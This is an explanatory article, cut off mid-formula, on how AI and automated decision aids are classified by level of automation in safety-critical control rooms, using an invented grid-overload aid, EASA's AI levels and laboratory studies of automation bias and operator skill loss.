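# Introducing AI decision aids step by step in safety-critical operations

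## Decision aids and levels of automation in control work

Control work means monitoring a large technical system, usually from a room some distance away, and adjusting it to keep it within safe limits. Air traffic controllers do this work, as do crews in electricity control rooms and nuclear plants. In many such jobs, a computer already runs the process from second to second while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control. In *Supervisory Control Systems*, a chapter for the US National Research Council, Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983) also found such jobs in chemical plants, on ships, in urban transit and in the monitoring of hospital patients. The people who do these jobs must quickly take in a lot of information and draw fairly complex inferences from it, and their decisions can have serious consequences.

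In an electricity grid, an operator's mistake can have serious consequences because overloads can spread. A power line heats up as it carries more current, and if it stays above its limit for too long, protective equipment disconnects it. Its power then shifts to neighbouring lines, which may exceed their own limits. An operator who misreads one line's load, or reads it correctly but acts ten minutes late, can let a local fault grow into a regional blackout. The operator also cannot pause the grid to think, because homes and hospitals need power continuously.

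A decision aid is a tool that does part of an operator's work of noticing, interpreting, choosing or acting. It may run on fixed rules or on a machine-learning model. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a person used to perform. Under this definition, even a program that only sorts alarms by urgency is automation once it replaces the operator's own sorting.

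### An example: one aid in four forms

In this invented example, an electricity company wants help with overloaded lines. One of its lines has a limit of 400 megawatts and is carrying 360 at 14:10 on a hot afternoon. The company could install an aid in any of four forms.

- Form A shows the load on each line, so the operator sees 360 out of 400.
- Form B forecasts an overload: at the present rate the line will pass its limit at 14:40.
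- Form C recommends a switching action, such as opening a certain circuit breaker so that some of the power takes another route.
- Form D carries the action out by sending the command to the breaker.

As is usual in practice, each form keeps the functions of the earlier ones. With form A the operator still has to see the overload coming, think of a remedy and apply it, while with form D the operator may only have to watch. The possible mistakes also differ. A faulty sensor in form A puts one wrong number on a screen, where an experienced operator may notice that it does not fit the others. If form C does not account for a line that is out for maintenance, it may recommend a switching action that overloads a third line. The operator then has to spot the flaw in a finished plan, whereas form D may have opened the breaker before anyone looks.

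### The ten levels

The best-known scale for describing such differences comes from work under the sea. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, with their mechanical arms and sensors. Human divers were reaching the depths at which they could no longer work safely, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do one-of-a-kind jobs alone. The practical course was to give some computer help to a machine that a person still directed. That left many possible arrangements between hand control and full autonomy, and Sheridan and Verplank divided them into ten levels. In simplified form they are:

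1. The computer gives no help, and the operator decides and does everything.
2. The computer lists all the possible actions.
3. It cuts the list down to a few.
4. It proposes one action.
5. It proposes one action and carries it out if the operator approves.
6. It carries out its chosen action unless the operator vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts on its own and always reports to the operator afterwards.
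8. It acts on its own and reports only when the operator asks.
9. It acts on its own and reports only when its own program calls for a report.
10. It decides and acts with no part for the operator at all.

Level 6 treats the operator's silence as consent, while level 5 requires approval. Suppose the aid proposes to open the breaker just as the operator starts a three-minute telephone call with a power station. At level 5 the breaker stays closed until the operator comes back. At level 6, with a two-minute veto period, it opens during the call, although the computer's analysis is the same. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator learns afterwards, which matters a great deal to someone who may later have to take over.

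However, the scale describes how people and computers share the work of choosing and carrying out actions, and it covers little of the work that comes earlier. Form B proposes no action, so on a strict reading it belongs at level 1, the same level as having no aid. Yet an operator who receives a forecast half an hour ahead does a different job from one who has to work it out from the line loads.

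### The four types

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) filled this gap in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far, and they stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Their model divides the work a machine can take over into four types, which follow the order in which a person deals with a problem, and allows a range of levels of automation within each. Much of the later literature calls these types "stages".

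*Information acquisition* is the gathering, filtering and highlighting of data, as in form A. *Information analysis* combines the data into an assessment or a prediction, as in form B. *Action selection* chooses among the possible responses, as in form C, and *action implementation* carries out the chosen response, as in form D. The same division applies in a hospital, where one device may flag abnormal symptoms, another may combine them into a diagnosis, a third may recommend a treatment, and an infusion pump may deliver the drug.

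The level of automation is then the machine's share of the work within one type. Every form of the grid aid could come in a weaker and a stronger version:

| Type of automation | Form | At a low level | At a high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | A | Shows all line loads as measured | Hides every line below 90% of its limit |
| Information analysis | B | Plots the recent trend of each load | Gives a single verdict: overload at 14:40 |
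| Action selection | C | Lists all available switching actions | Settles on one action and shows no others |
| Action implementation | D | Prepares the command for the operator to send | Sends the whole series of commands itself |

The levels of the four types can vary more or less independently. A company could automate the forecast completely and leave the choice of action entirely to its staff. It could also have an operator diagnose the overload unaided and then press a button that makes the computer choose a remedy. A proper description of an aid therefore has to give a level for each type, because a single number usually leaves out some of this information.

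The action-selection boundary separates aids that describe or interpret the situation (forms A and B) from aids that recommend or choose a response (forms C and D). Pooled laboratory experiments suggest that the drawbacks of automation are most likely to appear at this boundary.

The four types rest on a simplified model of how people process information, and some researchers doubt that it holds outside the laboratory. In a reply to David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that such models may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, which would explain why the models' predictions do not always match real-life observations. The types and levels can still describe what an aid does, even if they turn out to be poor predictors of how a crew will respond to it.

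### Degree of automation

Researchers who compare aids often want to know which of two involves more automation overall. For this they use the degree of automation, a rank order that combines types and levels. It rests on three postulates, each of which assumes that everything else about the two aids is equal:

1. A higher level within the same type is more automation. A form C that settles on one switching action ranks above a form C that lists them all.
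2. A later type is more automation. An aid that recommends an action ranks above one that only forecasts the overload.
3. It follows that higher levels across a greater number of types are also more automation. Form D, which gathers, forecasts, chooses and acts, ranks above a form A that merely displays.

These rules cannot rank some pairs of aids. Suppose one supplier offers an aid that issues a complete forecast by itself, hides the measurements behind it and suggests no remedy. A second supplier's aid makes no forecast, but once the operator has decided that an overload is coming, it lists every switching action that the equipment allows. The first aid automates an earlier type at a high level, and the second automates a later type at a low level. The forecasting aid has the stronger claim under the first postulate, and the listing aid has it under the second. Resolving the conflict would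 require a common scale for levels and types, with known distances, so that a given amount of analysis could be equated with a given amount of action selection. Nobody has built such a scale, and it may not be possible.

Even when the rules can rank two forms, they don't give the distance between them. Form B ranks above form A, and form C above form B, but the two moves may not be equally large. A company that plans to go from A to D in three equal steps has no measurement to show that the steps are equal.

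### What happens to the operator

In routine operation, a higher degree of automation usually makes the work faster or better and leaves the operator with less to do. Problems arise when the aid fails. The classic account of these problems is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper by a psychologist at University College London. It covers process industries such as chemical plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

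Bainbridge started with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Both tasks depend on abilities that automation weakens.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator may have lost this skill. When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the situation calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge of the process also suffers, because people build it by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated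 plants of the time relied on the experience of former manual operators, which their successors could not be expected to have.

Operators also need to know what the process is doing right now. Those who controlled a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must suddenly take over from a machine has no time to do this and has to act on very little information.

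Monitoring is also difficult for people. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can watch instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. In the grid example, a form D that keeps steering power around a weakening part of the network could hold every reading near normal until no spare routes remained. If the company installed the computer because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". The paper's final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the largest investment in training.

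Bainbridge based this argument on other people's studies and on observation of industry, not on a new experiment. Fine manual control matters less to a grid operator who opens a breaker with a mouse click, but the points about knowledge and the current state of the process apply almost unchanged. They apply most strongly to form D, because Bainbridge had mainly automatic control in mind. The paper also warns that operators who follow advice react more slowly than those who work out the sequence for themselves, and get no practice in thinking. Bainbridge speculated that even a very clear display might teach people less about the process, because they hardly have to think to take it in. If so, this would affect form A too.

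Human-factors researchers have since settled on names for the conditions that Bainbridge described. The most general is *situation awareness*, which Mica Endsley divided into perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. A grid operator with good situation awareness sees that the line carries 360 megawatts, understands that the load is high because a parallel line is out for repair, and expects the load to pass the limit when people come home and switch on their air conditioning.

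An operator is *out of the loop* when they have lost track of the process because a machine has been handling it. For example, form D reroutes power eleven times overnight and then stops working, and the operator on duty does not know which breakers are open.

*Complacency* means checking an aid too little because it has worked well for a long time. For example, after six months of correct forecasts from form B, an operator might stop comparing them with the line loads and miss the first wrong forecast. If Bainbridge was right about the half-hour limit, even conscientious people will become complacent, although the word sounds like a reproach.

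*Automation bias* appears in the operator's decisions. An operator may make an error of commission by following wrong advice, such as opening the breaker that form C recommends although the screen shows that this will overload another line. An operator may also make an error of omission, which means missing a problem because the aid did not report it, such as overlooking a visible overload when form B gave no warning.

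These conditions can reinforce one another, and they often begin with a benefit. An aid lowers the operator's workload, so the company reasonably gives the operator more lines to monitor. The operator then pays more attention to the new lines and less to the ones the aid covers. The operator becomes less aware of what is happening on the covered lines, but daily results don't show this as long as the aid keeps working.

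The company therefore has to decide at which level its aid should start and what it should know before moving the aid up a level. If it starts with form D, it gets the largest savings immediately but may not learn how its operators cope with a wrong switching action until one happens. If it never moves beyond form A, it may miss forecasts that would have prevented overloads. Suppose it starts with form B and, after a year, the supplier reports that 98% of the forecasts were right. The company still does not know whether its operators noticed the 2% that were wrong, or whether they could reroute the power themselves if the screen went blank.

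## Classifying an aid task by task

A supplier could sell all four forms of the grid aid as "decision support", although they leave the operator with very different work. To find out what an aid takes over, a company has to start from the operator's tasks and work through four steps:

1. List the tasks of the people who will use the aid.
2. Split each task into information acquisition, information analysis, action selection and action implementation.
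3. Record who does each part now and who would do it with the aid.
4. Mark where the aid crosses the action-selection boundary.

Listing the tasks takes some judgement, because "run the grid" is too broad to classify and "read the load on line 12" involves no choice. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives advice on this for AI systems in aircraft and air traffic control. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024) advises companies to describe each task at the highest level at which the person and the system interact. In one of its examples, a pilot and an AI system bring an aircraft down together, with the system managing speed and the pilot managing attitude. The task to classify is the descent rather than each throttle movement.

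EASA warns that dividing a system into small functions can make its rating too high, because users were never meant to oversee some of those functions. Form A, for instance, might automatically select the more reliable of two sensors. Strictly speaking, the machine has made a choice and carried it out, but operators never made that choice themselves.

A grid operator's task list might include keeping line loads within limits, approving maintenance work and restoring supply after a fault. Rare tasks belong on it too. EASA likewise asks companies to describe both normal operation and situations in which the system does not perform as expected.

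The table below covers the task of keeping line loads within limits. Suppose the operator currently has to look up the loads on a separate screen for each substation.

| Part of the task | Now | Form A | Form B | Form C | Form D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition: find the load on every line | Operator | Aid shows all loads | Aid | Aid | Aid |
| Analysis: judge whether and when a line will pass its limit | Operator | Operator | Aid forecasts 14:40 | Aid | Aid |
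| Selection: choose a remedy | Operator | Operator | Operator | Aid recommends, operator decides | Aid |
| Implementation: open the breaker | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator | Aid |
| Across the action-selection boundary? | – | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The aid crosses the boundary between forms B and C, where the word "aid" first appears in the selection row. Moving from C to D changes two rows, because the operator loses both the final say over the remedy and control of the switching. If the company only wants faster switching, it could buy an aid that sends the commands for whatever action the operator has chosen. That would automate implementation without changing the selection row.

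Each task needs its own table, because the same aid can cross the boundary in one task but not in another. For maintenance requests, for example, form C is an analysis aid. If a repair crew asks to take a line out of service at 15:00, form C can forecast that a neighbouring line will be close to its limit by then. But it recommends only switching actions, so the operator still decides without a recommendation whether the crew may start.

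### Hard cases

Some borderline aids can't be classified by their functions alone. The company then has to look at how the aid affects the operator's choice.

A ranked alarm list that sorts power lines by how much of their limit they have used only arranges measurements, which is information acquisition. A list that ranks them by how soon each will overload makes predictions, which is analysis. Neither version recommends an action, but if 40 alarms arrive within a minute and operators only have time to work from the top down, the ranking determines which fault they deal with first. The aid is then selecting actions for the task of setting priorities. If operators regularly skip down the list, they are still making that choice themselves.

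**A display that hides "irrelevant" data.** The stronger version of form A hides every line below 90% of its limit. Most of those lines have spare capacity, so the operator could send the surplus power through them. An operator who no longer sees them may think of two remedies instead of five. This aid nominally only acquires information, but the selection row should record that it narrows the options. The effect is smaller if operators can bring the hidden lines back with one click and do so.

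**A forecast with only one possible remedy.** Suppose that only one breaker can relieve the line. Form B names no action, but the staff know which action its forecast implies because the network, not the aid, has narrowed the options. The operator can still wait, for instance to see whether the load drops when a storm cools the city. As long as the operator makes that choice, the forecast counts as analysis. If the company then writes a procedure that requires staff to open the breaker whenever form B forecasts an overload, the aid in effect selects the action, even though its software has not changed.

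**A single recommendation with an "accept" button** puts the aid across the boundary, because the aid has picked one action out of several. The entry in the implementation row depends on what the button does. If it only closes the message, and the operator opens the breaker from the usual screen, the operator still implements the action. If it sends the command, the aid implements the action as well as selecting it. The button also makes accepting easier than choosing a different remedy, which may take the operator through four screens instead of one click.

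If an action proceeds unless the operator vetoes it within 30 seconds, the aid both selects and implements the action. The veto's usefulness depends on how long a proper check takes. If the operator needs two minutes to compare a switching action with the maintenance schedule, a 30-second veto will stop only actions that look wrong at a glance.

Classifying these cases by the aid's label would be faster but often wrong. The label describes what the supplier meant the aid to do, whereas the operator's errors depend on what the operator still works out unaided. An operator who compared three remedies before choosing the one the aid recommended knows why the other two were worse, while one who clicked "accept" without comparing them does not, even if both used a product with "support" in its name and had the right to refuse. Suppliers also have a commercial reason to prefer a modest label wherever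 a regulator attaches more requirements to a higher level. A company can check the aid's real effect by giving operators the same situation with and without it and comparing the remedies they consider.

### EASA's levels

EASA started from the same four types, which it took from Parasuraman and colleagues, and added the question of who has authority. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. The result is a scale of three levels, each with two parts:

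| Level | What the system does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | Supports information acquisition or analysis | Full |
| 1B: human assistance | Supports decision-making | Full |
| 2A: human-AI cooperation | Decides and acts automatically under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B: human-AI collaboration | Decides and acts automatically under the user's supervision | Partial |
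| 3A: safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts; the user can override it after an alert | Limited |
| 3B: non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable |

The line between levels 1A and 1B is the same as the action-selection boundary. Level 1A includes sorting information and making predictions, and 1B begins where the system helps the user choose between courses of action. Two options are enough, so a system that suggests one radio frequency for the pilot to confirm or amend is at 1B.

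At Level 2 the system can select and carry out actions, and the user can step in at any time. At 2A the user can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. EASA gives the example of an automatic landing, in which the system decides to land but the pilot can still break off the approach.

EASA uses 2A for cooperation between user and system, and 2B for collaboration. In cooperation, the system helps the user reach the user's own goal, following a division of tasks that the designers set in advance. In collaboration, the user and the system pursue a shared goal and can reassign tasks as they work. They therefore need to communicate well and share a picture of the situation, though EASA concedes that a machine has a representation of the situation rather than awareness of it. Its example of 2B is a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew, which discusses with the pilot,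 in ordinary language, how to divide the tasks.

On the grid, a 2A version of form D might always reroute power on the same five lines while the operator handles the rest. A 2B version might offer to take on two more lines when a storm arrives, and hand them back when the operator has time again. In both versions, the designers fix the full set of tasks the aid could take on, but the division of those tasks between the aid and the operator changes during operation only at 2B.

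At Level 3A the user no longer follows every action. EASA describes someone who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert, a role that doesn't exist at Level 3B.

Unlike the entries in a task table, an EASA level never changes during use and covers the whole system, which is rated at the highest level of any of its functions. If a company buys form D, gets the whole product approved and then leaves automatic switching off for a year, its system is still at Level 2 or above. A general-purpose assistant, which may work at different levels from one request to the next, would also be rated at its highest level throughout. A single rating helps a regulator decide which requirements apply, but it is less useful to a shift manager who wants to know what the operators are doing this month.

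EASA also classifies only systems that contain a machine-learning model. An alarm sorter that runs on fixed rules gets no AI level, although it may change the operator's work as much as one trained on data, so a task table should include both kinds of sorter.

Issue 02 is unclear about how to classify the accept button. EASA puts a system at 2A if it automatically carries out an action that the user has chosen, but also notes that automatic implementation may occur at Level 1 and does not affect the rating there. A button that sends the command could therefore be at 1B or 2A. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt, so the button is rated 2A. The 30-second veto also fits 2A, provided the operator can really check and stop every action in that time. Otherwise the operator does not have full authority, and the aid belongs at a higher level.

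The scale does not measure how much damage a failure could do. EASA gives each system a separate assurance level for that, and for now it will not accept machine learning in the most safety-critical components, whatever their AI level.

### How far EASA's rules have come

EASA's first Concept Paper, from December 2021, covered only Level 1, and Issue 02 added Level 2. Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026) adds Level 3. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. EASA published the proposal on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August.

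The scale is still changing at both ends. EASA (2026), a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, lists a Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision. At the other end, Soudain, the head of the agency's AI programme, put a question mark beside a possible "Level 3C or 4" for autonomous AI in his 2024 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*. He made it depend on whether such systems would be acceptable under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI.

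The personal blog *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026) describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3 in the new issue. Either a remote person steps in after an alert, or an independent technical system takes the place of the human monitor.

The Concept Papers are not binding; binding rules have to come from a separate rulemaking task. EASA published its first proposal under that task on 10 November 2025. The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA wrote in response to the AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal prepares the industry for requirements at Levels 1 and 2. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would adapt the general framework to the rules of each field of aviation.

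*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 10 September 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards these field-specific requirements. By then, a supplier of an air traffic aid could design for the Concept Paper and the draft specifications, but not yet for final rules in its own field. This is consistent with the timetable in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller), which gives 2024 to 2027 as the period for rulemaking and further guidance.

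### The same aid on different scales

Particle accelerators also have control rooms, where operators set up a beam and keep it stable. Reimann, Miyahara and colleagues (2026), in *Status of Accelerator Automation in the Community*, proposed a scale for them, which they modelled on the car industry's levels of driving automation. In short form:

- Level 0: operators set currents and voltages by hand.
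- Level 1: monitoring tools and software interlocks assist them, and they tune the machine through physical quantities instead of raw settings.
- Level 2: operators start routines that adjust several settings automatically.
- Level 3: the machine keeps itself running in stable conditions, and operators step in only when goals or conditions change.
- Level 4: all major procedures run automatically, and operators start and supervise them.
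- Level 5: routine operation needs no operator, even for recovery from faults, unless something requires physical repair.

Nobody designed these scales for electricity grids, but their definitions are clear enough to try applying to the grid aid. The table also includes Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels.

| Aid | Ten levels | EASA | Accelerator scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form B: forecast | 1 | 1A | 1 |
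| Form C: recommendation only | 4 | 1B | 1 |
| Form C with an accept button that sends the command | 5 | 2A | 2 |
| Action after a 30-second veto period | 6 | 2A or higher | 3 |
| Form D: acts, then reports | 7 | 2A to 3A, depending on how far the operator can intervene | 3 |

A forecast and a recommendation are three levels apart on the oldest scale, half a level apart on EASA's, and at the same level on the accelerator scale. A laboratory that added recommendations to its displays would therefore cross the boundary into action selection, but its rating on the accelerator scale would not change.

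A software interlock can shut off the beam by itself when a reading passes a limit, so it selects and implements an action. It counts as Level 1 assistance on the accelerator scale, but if it contained a machine-learning model, it would be at Level 2 or above under EASA's definitions.

Part of the difference comes from what each scale measures. Reimann and colleagues' scale applies to a whole facility, EASA's to one AI system, and the task table to one aid's share of one task. A facility can run its beam automatically for weeks and still need six people to start it up after a shutdown, so its rating depends on whether the rater is considering steady running or startup.

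Experts who use the same scale don't always agree. Reimann and colleagues collected 29 complete responses around a workshop in September 2025. Each respondent rated a machine as it was then, as it would be after planned upgrades, and as it might be in about ten years. For each of two accelerators, two people answered independently, which gave six pairs of ratings. Four of those pairs differed by one level. The researchers put the typical disagreement at about half a level.

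That figure is based on only two machines, and at least half of the six pairs concern plans and predictions. It is still a reason to be careful with the survey's main results. Roughly a third of the accelerators were at Level 1, only the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was at Level 4, and none was at Level 5. A one-level gap between two laboratories may come from differences between the raters. People who fill in a task table can also disagree, but they can see which cell they disagree about.

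### Levels from a decision ladder

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, began instead with a decision ladder, a kind of diagram that the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen introduced in the 1970s. A ladder lists the activities that lead from noticing a problem to acting on it, along with what the operator knows after each one. For the overloaded line, the operator might notice an alarm, then read the loads and learn that one line is at 360 megawatts. Looking for the cause would show that a parallel line is down. The operator would then compare remedies to determine which breaker to open, plan the switching and carry it out.

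Yang and colleagues drew such a ladder for operators in a nuclear plant's main control room. They divided it into levels of automation according to its activities and states of knowledge, then used these levels to rank degrees of automation for control tasks. They compared several degrees in a simulated task on a steam generator, which uses heat from the reactor to turn water into steam. D7, which they call "consensual operation", and D8, "high automation", gave the best combined effectiveness.

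High levels of automation worked better than low levels on this task. But the finding comes from a single simulated task, and a combined measure can hide poor performance during failures behind strong routine performance. It would be a mistake to assume that D7 and D8 are the right levels for another control room.

The ladder also helps with filling in a task table, because Rasmussen drew it with shortcuts for the rungs that experienced people often skip. A veteran who sees a familiar overload on a hot afternoon may go straight from the alarm to the usual breaker without comparing remedies. Form B's forecast may prompt this operator to act directly, while a trainee with the same forecast still has to think of a remedy. The table should therefore describe how the people on shift actually work, and the company may need separate entries for veterans and trainees if they work differently.

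### Recording human control separately

Most of these scales assume that when the machine does more, the person controls less. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejected that assumption in 2020. He treats computer automation and human control as separate dimensions that can each be high or low. A digital camera is high on both because it sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer frames the picture, previews it and decides when to take it. An airbag is high on automation and low on control because it must deploy before a person could approve it.

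EASA's scale partly allows for this. At level 2A, the system acts automatically and the user keeps full authority, so automation and user authority can both be high. But from 2B upwards, the user's authority falls as the level rises.

Shneiderman also has doubts about the idea of teamwork behind Level 2B. Xu (2026) reports in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* that Shneiderman and other critics fear people may lose oversight and control if they treat AI as a teammate. Xu accepts designs that draw on teamwork as long as humans keep the leading role and the final authority. Level 2B is a borderline case under that condition because the user can intervene in every action and remains accountable for the operation, but the system makes some decisions with relative independence.

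For the task table, Shneiderman's argument means adding rows for what the operator can set, change, stop and undo. Two versions of form D can have identical entries for all four types and still differ in these rows:

| | Form D with little control | Form D with a lot of control |
|---|---|---|
| Before it acts | The supplier decides which breakers it may use | The operator decides which breakers it may use and how much power it may move |
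| While it acts | The operator has one emergency stop | The operator sees the plan and can change or stop any part of it |
| Afterwards | The operator has to work out how to reverse the switching | One command restores the earlier arrangement |

The extra rows also help with simple aids. A display that hides lines and doesn't let the operator bring them back has little automation, so it would look harmless without the control rows, which show that it gives the operator little control.

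The two dimensions are not completely independent, because either the operator or the aid makes any single decision, such as which breaker to open at 14:40. A well-designed form D can still preserve the operator's control over the limits within which the aid decides, and over what happens next. The operator also needs enough time to use that control. If form D completes three switching steps in two seconds, the operator cannot in practice use the right to stop any of them, and the table should record this.

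## How each level affects operators in laboratory experiments

To study how an aid changes its operator's work, researchers usually give several groups the same task but different aids, and one group often works without any. They first measure routine performance while the aids work correctly, and then they make the aids fail. They can switch an aid off, so that people have to do the whole task by hand, or let it give wrong advice and count how many people follow it. On the grid, the first failure would be a blank screen where form B's forecast used to be, and the second would be a forecast for the wrong line. An aid may leave people well prepared for one of these failures and badly prepared for the other.

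### Taking over when the aid stops

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning. When the expert system failed, people took longer to decide on their own, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept while the system was working.

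Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A grid operator has to look at a line's load, its trend and the neighbouring lines to work out that the line will overload at 14:40. An operator who reads "14:40" on a screen may take in only the time. If the screen then goes blank, the first operator already has most of the picture in mind, while the second has to build it. The results fit this explanation, although a link between low awareness and slow decisions does not prove that one caused the other.

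In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) compared three aids on a task closer to control-room work. Each of the 56 participants, all engineering students, looked after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits by itself until something broke, such as a valve that leaked or stuck open. An alarm then came on, and the student had to work out which of nine possible faults had occurred and send the matching repair order. The repair took 60 seconds, during which the student kept the affected part of the system stable by hand. The students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

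One group of 14 worked without an aid throughout. The other three groups, also of 14, had aids that correspond roughly to forms B, C and D of the grid aid:

- The diagnosis aid named the fault and left everything else to the student.
- The recommendation aid also listed the necessary actions, which the student then carried out.
- The execution aid carried out all the steps itself once the student had confirmed its diagnosis and plan, which puts it at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

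After a day of training, the students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. The aids were off in the first block, on in the next three and off again in the last, so the researchers could compare each student's manual work before and after two hours with an aid.

| | Diagnosis aid | Recommendation aid | Execution aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the correct repair order, aid working | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
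| Time with oxygen out of range, aid working | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Oxygen control by hand afterwards, compared with before | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

All three aids improved routine performance. The students correctly diagnosed between 81% and 86% of faults before they had an aid, and almost all faults with one. The group without an aid reached 91% over the same three blocks. The execution aid brought the largest benefits and reduced the students' workload the most.

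The execution aid's advantage in oxygen control is easy to explain, since it was the only aid that did some of the controlling. The faster repair orders are more surprising, because all three aids supplied the diagnosis in the same way. The students with the execution aid accepted the diagnosis sooner. For the most complicated faults, fully checking it meant changing something in the system and watching how it reacted, and this group often skipped that step. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people who no longer had to operate the controls during repairs also stopped using them to test a diagnosis.

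Without the aids in the last block, all the groups diagnosed faults as accurately as at the start, and faster. At oxygen control, the students who had used the diagnosis or recommendation aid had improved with practice, while those who had used the execution aid had become slightly worse. The researchers found this difference by comparing the first two groups, pooled, with the third, and they described the evidence as weak. It tentatively suggests that the execution aid somewhat reduced students' skill at the controls but had little effect on their knowledge of the system.

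This agrees with an earlier experiment on thirty people, which Endsley and Kaber (1999) reported in *Level of Automation Effects on Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload*. Automating the implementation of actions helped them in normal operation but made it harder to recover when the automation failed. In Endsley and Kiris's navigation task, too, the group that slowed down most had an expert system resembling the execution aid. Having to give consent evidently did not keep that group ready to take over.

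### Following wrong advice

At the end of the fourth block, Manzey and colleagues added a seventh fault, for which the aids gave their first wrong diagnosis. The researchers had told the students that their aid was very reliable but not perfect, and had warned them to check each diagnosis before sending a repair order.

Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without an aid got the same fault wrong, so it was not especially hard to diagnose. The type of aid made no detectable difference. In groups of 14, six students made the error with the diagnosis aid (42.9%), seven with the recommendation aid (50%) and five with the execution aid (35.7%). An experiment this small could easily miss a moderate difference between aids, so it does not prove that they are equally risky.

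Eleven of those 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. They spent as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down once the readings contradicted the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking at something without seeing it. They ran a second experiment with 88 students, stopping the simulation right after the decision to ask what each student had just checked and seen. They concluded that people can follow wrong advice because they check too little, because they notice the contradiction and dismiss it, or because they look at the right readings without taking them in. A grid company that only logs whether its operators open the right screens would therefore miss some of these errors.

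Professional pilots made similar errors in a flight simulation. Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tailplane call for different responses, and a pilot may have little time to work out which is making the aircraft behave oddly. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that also recommended what to do. The two displays correspond to forms B and C of the grid aid.

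Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were wrong, the pilots did worse than those with no display. The harm was greater with the command display, and also when the pilots were unfamiliar with the type of icing. Manzey and colleagues write in their summary of the experiment that most of the harm came from pilots who followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

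A 2007 experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman on military command decisions compared an aid that only provided information with three that supported the decision to different degrees. All four aids improved decisions when the aid was right. When the aid was wrong, decisions were less accurate than unaided ones, and the loss was largest when the aid recommended one specific action as the best.

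These two experiments suggest that wrong recommendations do more harm than wrong descriptions, while the life-support experiment found no such difference. Time pressure may partly explain why the results differ. The students took almost half a minute over a typical diagnosis and could look up all the relevant readings, but a pilot on approach has less opportunity to check. If so, form C would be riskier for an overload that needs a response within a minute than for one forecast half an hour ahead, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

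### Pooling 18 experiments

In 2014, a German-American team published a meta-analysis of how the degree of automation affects operators. It combines the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, in fields including process control, air traffic control and drone control.

A meta-analysis normally averages effect sizes, which measure how much better or worse one group did than another. Most of the original papers did not report these, so the team used ranks instead. For each experiment, it ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at zero, and then by each outcome. Two conditions tied on an outcome unless the difference between them was statistically significant, meaning that it would be unlikely to arise by chance if the aids were equally good.

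The team compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, a number between –1 and +1. To calculate it, one takes every possible pair of conditions and checks whether the one with more automation also has the higher outcome. If all pairs run in the same order, tau is +1, and if all run in the opposite order, it is –1. With ties, the formula is

tau = (C – D) / √(P × Q)

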